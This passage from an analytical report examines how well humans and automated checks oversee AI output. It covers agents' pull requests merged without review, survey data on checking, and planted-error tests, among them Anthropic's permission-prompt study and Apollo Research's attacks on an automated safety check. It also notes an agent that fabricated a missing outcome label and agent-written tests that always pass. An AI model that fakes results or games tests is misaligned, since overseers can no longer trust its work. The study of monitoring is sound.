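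The type of change matters for the same reason. Agarwal and colleagues found that projects which merge some work without review skip it for 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their refactorings (which reorganize code without altering what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For human work, the share is between 8% and 14% for every type. The researchers think that projects choose what to review by risk. That may be sensible, but skipping review of tests is questionable. If an agent writes a test that passes no matter what the code does, every later change will seem safer than it is.

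### What a fast merge shows

Agents' pull requests are also merged faster than human ones. Agarwal and colleagues put the median time to merge for agents' pull requests at about 20 minutes in May 2025 and two to three hours in early 2026, while the median for human work rose from about five hours to eight. Gao and colleagues report that AI-assisted work by people who had written none of the existing code was merged in an average of 0.18 days (a little over four hours), compared with 3.68 days for similar contributors without AI.

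Like other elapsed times, these averages are weak evidence of how long anyone spent on review, but very short times are more informative. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* reports that people merged 9.6% of agents' pull requests within two minutes and without any recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of pull requests written by humans.

Code merged two minutes after a pull request opens may still have been checked, because code often exists for hours before someone opens the pull request, and a developer may have spent those hours testing it. A fast merge is good evidence that nobody checked the code only if the agent opened the pull request itself as soon as it finished writing. An organization that logs when an agent finishes its work should measure the time from that moment to the merge.

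### A company that doubled its output

Public projects include volunteer work, hobby projects and abandoned experiments, so their practices may differ from those of a business. He and colleagues had access to one company's internal records, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

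Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, partly because more developers were active. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company's review practice changed in response.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
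| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

Within months of the announcement, automated review had wider coverage than human review. Late in the period, the company also began merging some pull requests with only AI review and automatic approval.

These shares are slightly misleading about how hard reviewers were working. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. On that scale, the number with written comments from a human reviewer rose from about 39 to 65, while the number with no human review rose from about 11 to 99. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

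Among pull requests with written human comments, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from first edit to merge before the surge, and more than 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times still improved because more and more changes were merged without this kind of review.

A comparison between AI-written and human-written code would have missed the decline in human review, because review declined for all code, including code that people still wrote themselves. Within the same author's work in the same month, pull requests with the AI label were as likely to get a human review as those without it, and they drew about 9% more human comments after the target was set. An organization that tracks only the gap between AI and human work could therefore wrongly conclude that nothing had changed. It also needs to compare current review with review before it adopted AI.

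The study covers a single company with unlimited AI budgets and a public target, so its review load may have grown faster than most. Comments are also an imperfect measure of scrutiny, because a comment doesn't prove that the check was good, and some approvals without comments may have been careful. But reviewers doubled their approvals while writing the same number of comments, so they probably examined each change less closely than before. They might have kept up the same scrutiny if the changes had become much easier to review, but the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

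### Whether review by another AI counts as a check

A check must be able to catch a serious error, but either a person or an AI can do it. If an AI reviewer examined 84% of the company's pull requests, the number merged unchecked depends partly on whether that reviewer could catch serious errors.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI review should replace human approval as the condition for merging. Developers would get an immediate verdict from agents that run security scans, measure how much of the code the tests cover and record their reasoning, instead of waiting, sometimes for days, for a colleague. The paper also predicts that agents' explanations will be richer than a busy senior engineer's rushed comments. The records of He and colleagues give this argument some support, since the human review that AI would replace is often an approval with no comment.

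There is now good evidence that AI reviewers find real errors. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 pull requests from 98 public projects, each containing a bug that people had later confirmed. They gave these to AI reviewers without mentioning the bugs. The best reviewer, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its five most serious findings in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for a model from five months earlier. The best reviewer also found 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after the merge, so it would have caught many errors that got past whatever human review the projects had.

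But the 71.9% catch rate covers only bugs that humans eventually found, and nobody knows how the AI reviewers would do on bugs that are still undiscovered. Yang and colleagues also measured only whether a reviewer found the known bug, not how many of its other findings were false alarms. Developers who get five findings on every change, most of them trivial, may soon stop reading them. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers given AI-written reviews found more of the minor problems but not more of the serious ones, and saved no time.

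AI reviewers performed up to 25.5% worse on 800 pull requests from private code at one large company. They were also weaker on large changes that mixed several kinds of files. Many of the bugs in the company's code were impossible to recognise from the changed lines alone. This matches Manji's report that the two engineers at Bashi AI both thought review mattered when it tested a change against something outside the changed lines. A requirement that a customer mentioned on the phone is one example.

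An AI reviewer may also miss the same errors as the agent that wrote the code. Yang and colleagues saw reviewers trust misleading change descriptions or code comments. If an agent misunderstands a task and describes its work accordingly, the reviewer may judge the code against the same misunderstanding. How much this matters depends on how often different reviewers miss the same errors. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 72% of errors and a human catches 40%. If their misses are unrelated, 28% × 60%, or about 17% of the errors, get past both. If the human catches only errors that the AI also catches, 28% get past both, the same share as with the AI reviewer alone.

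AI review can't count as a check if it only produces comments that nobody has to read, because those comments don't stop code from being merged. Manji notes that GitHub's Copilot reviewer can now submit approvals that count towards a project's required number. Those approvals do affect whether code is merged, but they also let a change satisfy an approval rule without any human having seen it.

AI review should probably count as a check if its findings can block a merge and the team has measured its catch rate on the team's own code, for instance by planting errors, as Anthropic did when it compared its automated check with human testers. Otherwise, the team is relying on the AI reviewer's verdict, which is itself unchecked AI output. Either way, a team should report AI review separately from human review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a combined "reviewed" figure would have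 stayed high even as people stopped reviewing.

Separate figures are also useful because AI review can reduce unchecked reliance and increase dependence at the same time. A good AI reviewer catches most errors. But people also learn how a system works by reviewing changes to it. After two years of merging code on an AI's approval, a team may have code with few errors but nobody who could maintain it without the AI. Practitioners seem to worry about a related problem. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% named unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written pull request, compared with 14.6% for human-written ones.

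### What reverts and later defects add

All the measures so far describe the review. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, and later bug fixes are evidence about the code itself, because each can reveal an error that review missed and someone later noticed. Merge rates can't replace this evidence, because they reflect decisions by the same people whose scrutiny is in doubt. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* reports that people merged 81.2% of agents' pull requests when one person handled them and 80.3% when several did. That could mean one reviewer is as good as several, or that neither arrangement stops many errors.

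At the company with the doubled output, the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly as human review decreased. The researchers consider this evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is somewhat reassuring, but they also estimate that, with AI use at its April 2026 level, each developer produced 1.4 times as many reverts as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Bug fixes grew faster, to 2.6 times their earlier number, and the researchers couldn't tell whether these repaired old faults or new AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-labelled pull request, its developer was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature, but this comparison leaves out bugs found later or fixed by colleagues.

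A better method is to trace each bug back to the pull request that introduced it and look at how that pull request was reviewed. Software can find who last edited the faulty lines, but that edit often didn't cause the bug, for example if someone only moved the code to another file. When Yang and colleagues used an AI model to check 1,168 links between bugs and the changes blamed for them, it kept 736. An organization that skipped this check might blame the wrong change more than a third of the time.

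Even with correct links, comparing reviewed and unreviewed changes is difficult. Teams tend to leave their safest changes unread, so unreviewed code may have fewer defects even if review works well. Comparing changes of the same type and size helps, but serious defects are rare, so detecting a difference takes many changes. Suppose 2% of reviewed changes and 3% of unreviewed ones cause a serious defect within three months. A team would need about 3,800 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The invented team with 100 merges a month would need more than six years to collect that many.

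## Surveys of self-reported checking

System records cover only the tools an organization logs, so they miss checking that people do on paper or in their heads. Surveys can cover all of this checking, but their published results seem to contradict each other. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, found that 66% of employees who use AI had relied on its output at work without evaluating it. According to TechRadar's *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem*, only 24% of 2,000 UK workers verify an AI answer before acting on it. Yet Workday (2026), which sells personnel and finance software, announced that 77% of people who use AI every day review its work at least as carefully as a human's. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the questions and the respondents.

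### Three answers from one survey

Gillespie and colleagues, a team at the University of Melbourne working with the consulting firm KPMG, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Of these, 32,352 had jobs. One question asked how often they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating the information. 34% chose "never", 24% "rarely" and 42% "sometimes", "often" or "very often". The question set no time limit, so the 66% who chose an answer other than "never" could include people who did this once two years earlier as well as people who did it daily.

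In another question, respondents reported how often they verify the accuracy of AI output before using it. Fifty-six percent said most of the time or always, 40% rarely or sometimes, and 4% never. The same survey could therefore support a headline that two thirds of employees don't check AI output, or one that 96% do.

News reports often treat having ever relied on unchecked AI output as a habit. Desmarais wrote in *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job dont trust it* that most employees "admit they don't fact-check" AI results before using them. The study's own executive summary similarly reports that two in three rely on unevaluated output, without mentioning that over a third of this group do so rarely.

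People who use AI a lot are also more likely to answer yes to an "ever" question, even if they check as carefully as everyone else. Suppose an employee checks 98% of the AI items she uses and skips the rest at random. After ten items, there is an 18% chance that she has used at least one without checking it. After 50 items the chance is 64%, and after 200 it is 98%. A workforce of such people could easily produce a figure like 66%, although only 2% of the items they used were unchecked. If a company repeated the question every year, the figure would rise even if nobody's habits changed.

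### What "ever", "usually" and "always" do to the result

Consider an invented office with 100 employees who use AI.

| Share of AI items that the employee checks | Employees |
|---|---|
| All | 20 |
| Nine in ten | 40 |
| Half | 30 |
| None | 10 |

If everyone answers truthfully, a sponsor could report that 80% have used AI output without checking it at least once, that 60% check most of the time or always, or that 20% always check.

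The harm from unchecked errors depends on items, but the surveys count people, so none of the three results gives the share of items that went unchecked. If all 100 employees use the same number of items, that share is 29%. If the ten who never check use five times as many items as each of the others, it rises to 49%, but the survey results don't change.

TechRadar's article doesn't give the wording or answer options for the question behind its 24% figure. The 24% could be workers who always verify AI output, or workers who picked verification from a list of things they might do next, so the figure may mean very little checking or quite a lot.

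It is also unclear whether the 2,000 workers all use AI. YouGov's *One in three workers in Britain say they are using AI* reports that 32% use it for their job. If the 24% is a share of all workers, it could include most of those who use AI. But 39% of the 2,000 had acted on AI answers that turned out to be inaccurate or unsuitable, so at least 39% must have used AI. If both percentages have the same base, the share of AI users who verify is between 24% (if everyone uses AI) and 62% (24 ÷ 39, if only that 39% do).

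Workday's full report, *Beyond Productivity*, gives two versions of the 77% figure. In one passage, 77% of a group called "Low-Return Optimists" check AI output with *more* rigour than human work. In another, 77% of daily users check it with *the same or more* rigour. The groups differ as well as the claims, since only 62% of the Low-Return Optimists use AI daily.

If the figure is for the Low-Return Optimists only, it can't represent AI users in general. Workday defined this group as people who save a lot of time with AI and spend a lot of time correcting poor AI content. People who report hours of corrections will naturally report careful checking too. The sample was also unusual, since all 3,200 respondents worked at companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue and half were directors or above.

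Even a clear version of the question would measure the checking of AI output against how carefully respondents check their colleagues' work, which varies. A manager who barely glances at either her colleagues' reports or AI-written ones can truthfully say that she reviews both with equal care.

Surveys with similar wording seem to agree better. In the Melbourne data, 52% of students who use AI said they regularly engage critically with it. *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that less than half of students in another survey regularly check AI output. That survey covered 1,000 university students in Great Britain and is described in *AI and the Future of Work* (King's College London, 2026). The agreement is modest evidence that wording affects the results, but it doesn't show that either figure is accurate, since students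 in both surveys may have exaggerated in the same way.

### Who pays for the surveys

O'Reilly, which commissioned the UK survey, sells training courses. It blames a lack of training in the title of its announcement, *Employee AI Use Is Moving Faster Than Training and Governance* (2026), and one of its executives recommends "structured, role-specific AI training" as the solution. A low verification figure helps O'Reilly make the case for such training.

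Workday, by contrast, benefits when a survey finds that people spend hours checking AI output, because that finding makes its product more attractive. Its president argues that too many AI tools leave users to work out for themselves whether an answer is right, and that Workday's customers don't have to "fact‑check every answer on their own".

The polling firm Censuswide conducted the survey behind O'Reilly's warning about too little checking, and also surveyed 1,000 business decision-makers for UnlikelyAI, an AI company. Onrec's *AI mistrust is making work slower not faster* reports an estimate from the UnlikelyAI research that mistrust costs large UK businesses up to £29 billion a year, because staff spend so long checking and redoing AI work. The warning and the estimate could both be right, for example if people check too much in some jobs and too little in others. But a sponsor usually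 decides which questions to ask and which answers to publicise.

KPMG has an interest as well. It partly funded the Melbourne study, whose US summary, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), ends by inviting readers to discuss how KPMG can help with AI strategy. The university team states that it worked independently. More usefully, it published the questions and the distribution of answers, so readers can see that the 66% includes people who rarely skip a check.

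In the Melbourne survey, employees with AI training were more likely than others to report complacent or inappropriate use of AI (63% compared with 46%), a category that includes hiding AI use and breaking company policy as well as skipping checks. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often people used AI. Trained employees were also more likely to engage critically with AI most of the time (53% compared with 40%). Training may make people bolder or better at recognising and admitting their lapses, but a survey taken at one point in time is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

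### Why sincere people give wrong answers

People tend to give answers that make them look good, and most employees know they are supposed to check AI output. In ICS.AI's *UK employees want AI at work, but insist humans remain accountable* (2026), a survey of 2,000 employees by a company that sells AI to the public sector, 46% expected a human to sign off AI recommendations on important decisions, and another 37% expected humans to make the final decision. Employees who hold these views will be uncomfortable admitting that they sign off AI output without reading it. Gillespie and colleagues made their survey anonymous to encourage honesty, but warn that it may still understate complacent use.

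Their quality controls might also lower the figure. They removed people who completed the survey suspiciously fast or failed attention checks. This is good practice, but people who rush through a questionnaire may also rush through AI drafts.

Self-reports also depend on memory. An employee who used 200 AI-written paragraphs last month can't recall what she did with each, so she probably answers from her idea of how she normally works. If she intends to check everything, "most of the time" will feel right even after a month when deadlines kept her from checking that often.

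People also disagree about what checking means, and someone who has read a letter only for tone may sincerely say that she checked it. In the Melbourne survey, 56% of employees said they regularly "verify the accuracy" of AI output, while just under half said they regularly "critically evaluate" it. Verifying accuracy should be at least as demanding as critical evaluation, so some respondents probably counted a fairly light check as verification.

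Finally, people can't report errors they never noticed. The 39% of UK workers who said they had acted on bad AI answers include only those who later found out. The same limitation applies to the 56% in the Melbourne survey who said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. Suppose two teams each use 1,000 AI items, of which 40 are wrong, and the careful team discovers 30 of its errors while the careless team discovers four. On a survey question about how many AI errors people have come across, the careful team will report more than seven times as many and look worse.

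Comparing survey answers with logged behaviour would show how large these errors are, but Gillespie and colleagues, Workday and others published the answers without such a comparison. In the experiment described earlier, self-rated reliance only weakly predicted behaviour. This suggests that the gap between answers and behaviour can be wide, but the experiment concerned following advice rather than checking it.

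An organization that keeps logs can compare them with what its staff report. Suppose claims reviewers say they opened the claim file for 80% of last week's drafts, but the system recorded an opening for only 55%. Some of the 25-point gap may come from reviewers reading the file on paper or on a colleague's screen, and the rest comes from reviewers misremembering or overstating how often they checked. The department should match answers to logs by team rather than by name, because reviewers have more reason to overstate their checking if they know their manager can look up their individual answers.

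### Hidden use

Many employees conceal their use of AI. In the Melbourne survey, 57% had avoided revealing that they used AI or had presented its output as their own work, which the researchers call non-transparent use. Gillespie and colleagues report the two behaviors separately for Australia, where 60% had hidden their use and 51% had presented AI work as their own.

These are "ever" figures again, and a poll that asked a milder question found a lower number. *Third of workers coy about revealing their use of AI, says survey* (Booth, 2025) reports an Ipsos poll of over 1,500 British workers in which 33% said they didn't discuss their use of AI with their bosses. Some feared that doing so would call their ability into question. The Ipsos figure isn't purely a measure of concealment either, because a person can leave AI unmentioned without trying to hide it.

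Hidden AI use affects checking because reviewers can't give AI-assisted work extra attention if they don't know which work it is. In Founder Reports' *Nearly Half of U.S. Workers Have Had to Fix a Coworker's AI-Generated Work* (2026), 77% of 2,078 workers said they review AI-assisted work more carefully than other work.

Among employees whose organization had banned generative AI, 67% reported using AI in ways that break policy, such as uploading company information to public tools, compared with 33% where there was no policy. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that outright bans may be ineffective. Part of the difference may come from the definition, since employees can't break a rule their organization doesn't have.

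An employer that runs its own survey should expect less honest answers than an outside research team would get. Someone who hides her chatbot use from her manager is unlikely to reveal it on a form from the personnel department, even if the form promises anonymity. Employees would probably answer more honestly if an outside firm ran the survey and gave the employer only totals, with none for small teams.

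### Better questions

A survey can ask people whether they checked the last AI item they used, rather than how often they check. A single event is easier to remember, and people don't have to choose between words like "rarely" and "sometimes". The results also come closer to the share of items that go unchecked. In the invented office, about 29 of the 100 employees would describe an unchecked item.

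The result may need correcting for how much each person uses AI. If the ten employees who never check each use five times as many items as each of the others, 49% of items go unchecked, but the survey would still give about 29% because each person describes only one item. The survey should also ask how many AI items each person used that week, and heavy users' answers should get more weight. Sending the questions on different days also helps, because the last item before a Friday deadline may not be typical.

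The survey should ask what respondents did with an item of AI output rather than whether they checked it. Options might include comparing the figures with the source, reading the whole text, skimming it, running the code, or using the item as it was. The analyst can then decide which of these could have caught a serious error. Suppose 300 employees describe the last AI-written letter they sent, and 240 of them would say they checked it. Of those 240, 90 compared the letter with the file, 110 read it in full and 40 skimmed it. If only a comparison with the file could reveal a wrong sum, then 30% of the letters had a check that could catch that error, although 80% of the employees would say they checked.

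Respondents can still tick the option that sounds most diligent. A follow-up question about which document they opened makes that harder, and the organization can check some of the answers against its logs.

Authors and reviewers need separate questions because each may assume that the other has checked. Founder Reports found that 45% of respondents had at some time fixed or redone a colleague's work that they believed relied too heavily on AI. The figure was 57% for managers and 38% for non-managers. Authors may not know about these repairs. But asking whether people have ever made such repairs inflates this result too, since only 7% said it happens regularly. Managers see more people's work, so they have more chances to find something wrong. Respondents were also guessing how much of the work came from AI.

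Separate totals for authors and reviewers don't show how many documents went unchecked. Suppose authors compared 50 of 100 AI-drafted letters with the file, and reviewers compared 40. The number of letters that went out unchecked could be anywhere from 10, if the two groups never checked the same letter, to 50, if reviewers checked only letters that authors had already checked. To estimate the number, the organization has to ask authors and reviewers about the same letters.

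### The list experiment

A list experiment lets people admit to something without revealing that they did it. The researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups. The control group sees, say, four harmless statements about the past week:

- I worked from home on at least one day.
- I took part in a video meeting.
- I printed a document of more than 20 pages.
- I attended a training course.

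The other group sees the same four statements plus a fifth, "I used AI output without checking it." Everyone reports how many of the statements are true, but not which ones, so a person who answers "three" has not admitted to any particular statement.

Because the groups are random, they should differ on average only by the extra statement. If the control group averages 2.1 true statements and the other group averages 2.6, then

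share who used AI output without checking it = 2.6 − 2.1 = 0.5, or about 50%

A third random group could answer the question directly. If only 30% of that group admitted to it, the direct question would understate the true rate by about 20 percentage points because some people gave flattering answers.

The drawback is that the harmless statements add a lot of random variation. Suppose the standard deviation of the answers is about one in both groups, which is plausible for a list of this length. The margin of error at 95% confidence is then

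1.96 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups. With 500 people in each, it is about 12 percentage points, so the estimate of 50% could be anywhere from 38% to 62%. A direct question to the same 1,000 people would have a margin of about three points. Matching that precision with a list experiment would take roughly 16,000 people.

The method is therefore nearly useless for a single office. With 200 employees, the result would be 50% give or take 28 points. Tracking change is harder, because both surveys have a margin of error. Even with 1,000 people in each survey, a company couldn't distinguish a change of less than about 18 points from chance. The method suits a very large employer, or an industry body that surveys many companies at once.

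A list experiment also depends on the choice of statements. If all four harmless statements and the extra one are true of someone, answering "five" would expose her, so she may say "four". The list should include something that nearly everyone did and something that hardly anyone did, so that few people would count all or none of the harmless statements. The extra statement must not change how people answer the others. A list experiment removes only the incentive to give a flattering answer. It doesn't correct the answers of people who have forgotten, who consider a quick glance a check, or who think a colleague's draft was written without AI.

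### What only a survey can find

Despite these weaknesses, a survey is often the only practical way to find AI use outside the organization's own systems. In the Melbourne study, 70% of employees who use AI at work used free public tools, 42% used tools from their employer, and some used both. An employer that counted only activity in its own tools would have missed much of this use.

Suppose a company's logs show that 400 of its 1,000 staff used its AI assistant last month, while 65% of staff say in an anonymous survey that they used some AI tool at work. If the survey is accurate, about 250 people used only unlogged tools. The true number is probably higher, because people tend to conceal AI use rather than invent it, unless managers have been praising staff for using AI. The survey doesn't measure how much of those people's output went unchecked, but it does show that the company's log-based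 figures leave out more than a third of its AI users.

Surveys can also show why people skip checks, which logs rarely do. Gillespie and colleagues found that employees under more strain at work reported somewhat more complacent use of AI (a correlation of 0.31). Almost half of employees worried about being left behind if they didn't use it. Employees who understood AI better were more likely to engage with it critically, while those who trusted it more were less likely to. The researchers caution that these associations don't establish causes. For example, strain may lead people to skip checks, or mistakes from skipped checks may cause strain.

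A survey that asks employees whether they checked the last AI output they used can also ask those who didn't why not. Suppose 100 employees say they used their last AI draft without comparing it with the source. When asked why, 45 say they had no access to the source, 30 assumed a colleague would check, 15 had no time and 10 thought an error wouldn't matter. A course on verifying AI output would do little for most of them, because the 45 need access to the source and the 30 need to know whose job it is to check.

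## Planted errors and audits of accepted work

Surveys, logs and time stamps can show that a check was missing or very short, but not what share of the AI's errors reviewers catch. To measure this catch rate (s), an organization needs items it knows to be wrong. It can plant errors in the reviewers' normal work and count how many they stop. It can also have specialists re-examine a random sample of the items that reviewers accepted, to find errors that got through.

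These methods come closer to measuring the catch rate than any other indicator. Planting errors measures it directly, but only for the kinds of error someone thought to plant. An audit finds errors the AI actually made, but only those that reviewers missed, so calculating a catch rate from it also requires knowing how many errors there were to begin with.

### Airport bags and mammograms

The best-known use of planted errors is in airport security. Threat image projection software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. It then displays a message that the threat was artificial. A screener may never see a real bomb, so without projected images an airport could hardly measure how well its screeners find bombs.

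People are also more likely to miss targets when they are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Other researchers have replicated the effect many times.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) looked for the same effect among professionals at work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them with a known cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a large hospital. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed only 12%.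 All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work.

The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in normal work (20% versus 27%), although that difference could be due to chance. This fits the usual explanation that people who rarely see a target stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. The clinic and the laboratory session differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But Evans and colleagues point out that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

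A test in which ten of 20 drafts are wrong will therefore probably overstate how many errors reviewers catch on an ordinary day. Planting too many errors in ordinary work has the same effect. If the claims department adds 60 wrong drafts to its 10,000 a month, the error rate rises from 4% to about 4.6%, which should hardly matter. But if the AI made only ten errors a month, the same 60 would give reviewers seven times as many errors to find. They might well become more alert, which could be a good reason to keep planting errors, but the measured catch rate wouldn't hold once the planting stopped.

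### How to plant errors

The best planted errors are based on mistakes the AI has actually made, such as those that reviewers corrected or customers complained about. The organization should sort these mistakes by severity and by where a reviewer would have to look to notice them, then plant some of each kind, because a test with only misspelled names doesn't measure how often reviewers catch wrongly refused claims.

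Some of the planted errors should be omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The best one caught 71, and together they caught 93. In the seven that they all missed, Litvak had deleted information rather than inserted a mistake. Human reviewers might do better or worse on omissions, but an organization can't find out by planting only wrong statements.

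The size of a planted error also affects how often reviewers catch it. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and experts then reviewed the ratings. The experts caught 29% of the ratings that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. A department that plants only large errors will therefore overestimate how often its reviewers catch mistakes.

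Before the test starts, someone should also write down what counts as a catch. The experts in *EduPanel* disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But they revised their own rating in only 21% of cases with a planted error, barely more than the 17% of cases where the AI was right. The catch rate is therefore 44% if disagreeing is enough, but much lower if a catch requires revising the rating. For a draft letter, it is sensible to count a catch only if the reviewer rejects the letter or corrects the planted mistake itself.

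Planted errors should appear at random times, go to randomly chosen reviewers, and have no formatting that gives them away. Reviewers talk to each other, so each error needs replacing once a few people have seen it. Automated checks have a similar weakness, because their makers can tune them to a known test. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the automated check in Claude Code with synthetic attacks, it kept a second set that Anthropic never saw. Anthropic strengthened the check after seeing the first set, and the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. Results on the unseen set show that at least part of the improvement carries over to new attacks. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic. Likewise, the rate at which people miss planted errors should not be taken as the rate at which they miss real ones.

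Planted errors must never reach a customer, and the safest design blocks them whatever the reviewer decides. In the mammogram study, the researchers gave each planted case a fictitious name and number and blocked it from any official interpretation. The system told a radiologist that a case was a test only if she tried to file an abnormal report. An insurer could similarly invent claims for customers who don't exist, have the software stop every planted draft after the reviewer's decision, and compare the lists of planted and stopped drafts each evening. If a reviewer rejects a planted draft, the software should immediately tell her it was a test, so that she doesn't spend time repairing it.

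Staff should know that tests take place, though not when. All 14 radiologists had agreed in writing to take part, and none reported recognizing a planted case. Announcing the tests may make reviewers somewhat more careful, which would raise the measured catch rate above its level before the tests began. But a secret programme would be exposed once a reviewer noticed that a planted customer was fictitious, and the organization would then have to explain to staff why it had tested them without their knowledge.

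It also helps to plant some drafts known to be sound, as the radiologists' study did with 50 healthy mammograms. This gives a false override rate (f) as well as a catch rate.

When items pass through several layers of review, errors should be planted before the first layer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) proposes that AI companies report the share of planted flaws that get past both their AI monitors and their human reviewers. It notes that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week and that people review about 50 of them. A test that planted flaws only among those 50 might show a high catch rate, but it would not measure how many flaws never reach a person.

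### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran a planted-error test on people who supervise an AI agent and published the results in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did not run the command.

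The testers caught the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The 95% confidence interval is narrow, about 12% to 16%, because there were so many testers. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's head-to-head figures are enough to complete the comparison between the testers and the automated check.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
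| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using the testers and the automated check together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, rather than six. The commands the check missed were therefore probably harder for people to catch too.

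The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check stayed constant. Psychologists have long known that people become less vigilant during monotonous watching. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* observes that the older experiments used signals that appeared only briefly. A permission prompt stays on the screen until the user responds, so the testers missed dangerous commands that they had as long as they wanted to read.

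Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Anthropic doesn't report how the experimenters chose the moment for the dangerous command or how many testers saw it late. If people who click quickly get through more prompts, they would make up more of the group that saw the command after 50 prompts, which would lower the late figure even without fatigue.

The 13.6% may not apply to working programmers. The testers had an artificial project and nothing of their own to lose, whereas an engineer connected to her company's live systems has good reason to read more carefully. On the other hand, the command was clearly dangerous, and people would probably catch fewer subtle ones. Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the result could mean that about one tester in seven reads every prompt or that every tester reads about one prompt in seven, and these would call for different remedies.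 The published results also omit how many harmless commands the testers refused or the automated check blocked in the same experiment, so the false override rate is unknown for both. Anthropic used the experiment to justify making the automated check the default.

Even with these limits, the experiment is much better evidence that people approve prompts without reading them than the 97% approval rate was.

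### Errors that reviewers read past

Studies of office-like work report higher, though still low, catch rates. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians missed about two thirds of the errors, according to PC Med Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

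Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reported that most physicians in the study missed significant errors, but this could be true even if physicians caught most of the errors. If every physician had an 80% chance of catching each error, 59% would still miss at least one of the four. The share of errors missed is more useful, but it depends on only four errors. A fifth error that was much easier or harder to catch could have changed it noticeably, and testing more physicians would not have fixed this. More than 20% of the drafts were wrong, about four times the share of AI-drafted notes with a serious error in the Davis pilot. Physicians who see errors less often might catch an even smaller share of them, although they might also take more care when answering real patients.

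*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of which errors people miss. The researchers asked 20 professionals at a large technology company, working without AI help, to improve a plan and critique a finished data analysis, both presented as the work of an AI agent. They had planted eight defects, five in both documents and three only in the analysis.

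| What a reviewer had to do | Defects | Participants (of 20) who caught each |
|---|---|---|
| Judge what the text openly stated | 5 | 14, 12, 12, 8, 5 |
| Compare a claim with the evidence | 3 | 3, 0, 0 |

Participants caught defects of the first kind in 51% of opportunities and defects of the second kind in 5%. Fourteen participants noticed that the analysis, which was supposed to measure how many people used the product, left out everyone who hadn't used it. Nobody noticed that the results showed practically no relationship between two quantities while the text covered only what a strong relationship would have meant, or that the code skipped a step described in the text.

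Participants were told they didn't need to run the code and had only 30 minutes for both documents, so more time might have raised the second figure. Some of the defects are also debatable, such as the choice of a bar chart. But the difference between the two kinds is large, and it matches what happens when someone reads a draft letter without opening the file.

Some of the same participants had earlier missed an error that nobody had planted. They used an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, from data that didn't record who had left. The agent tended to make up the missing record from the same columns it then used for its predictions, so the model's almost perfect accuracy was meaningless. Of the 15 participants who completed a model, 11 produced one with this flaw, and none of the 11 noticed it. Ma and colleagues knew from their trials that the agent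 would usually make this mistake. An organization that knows of such a task can test its staff without planting an error, so nobody can object that the error was unrealistic.

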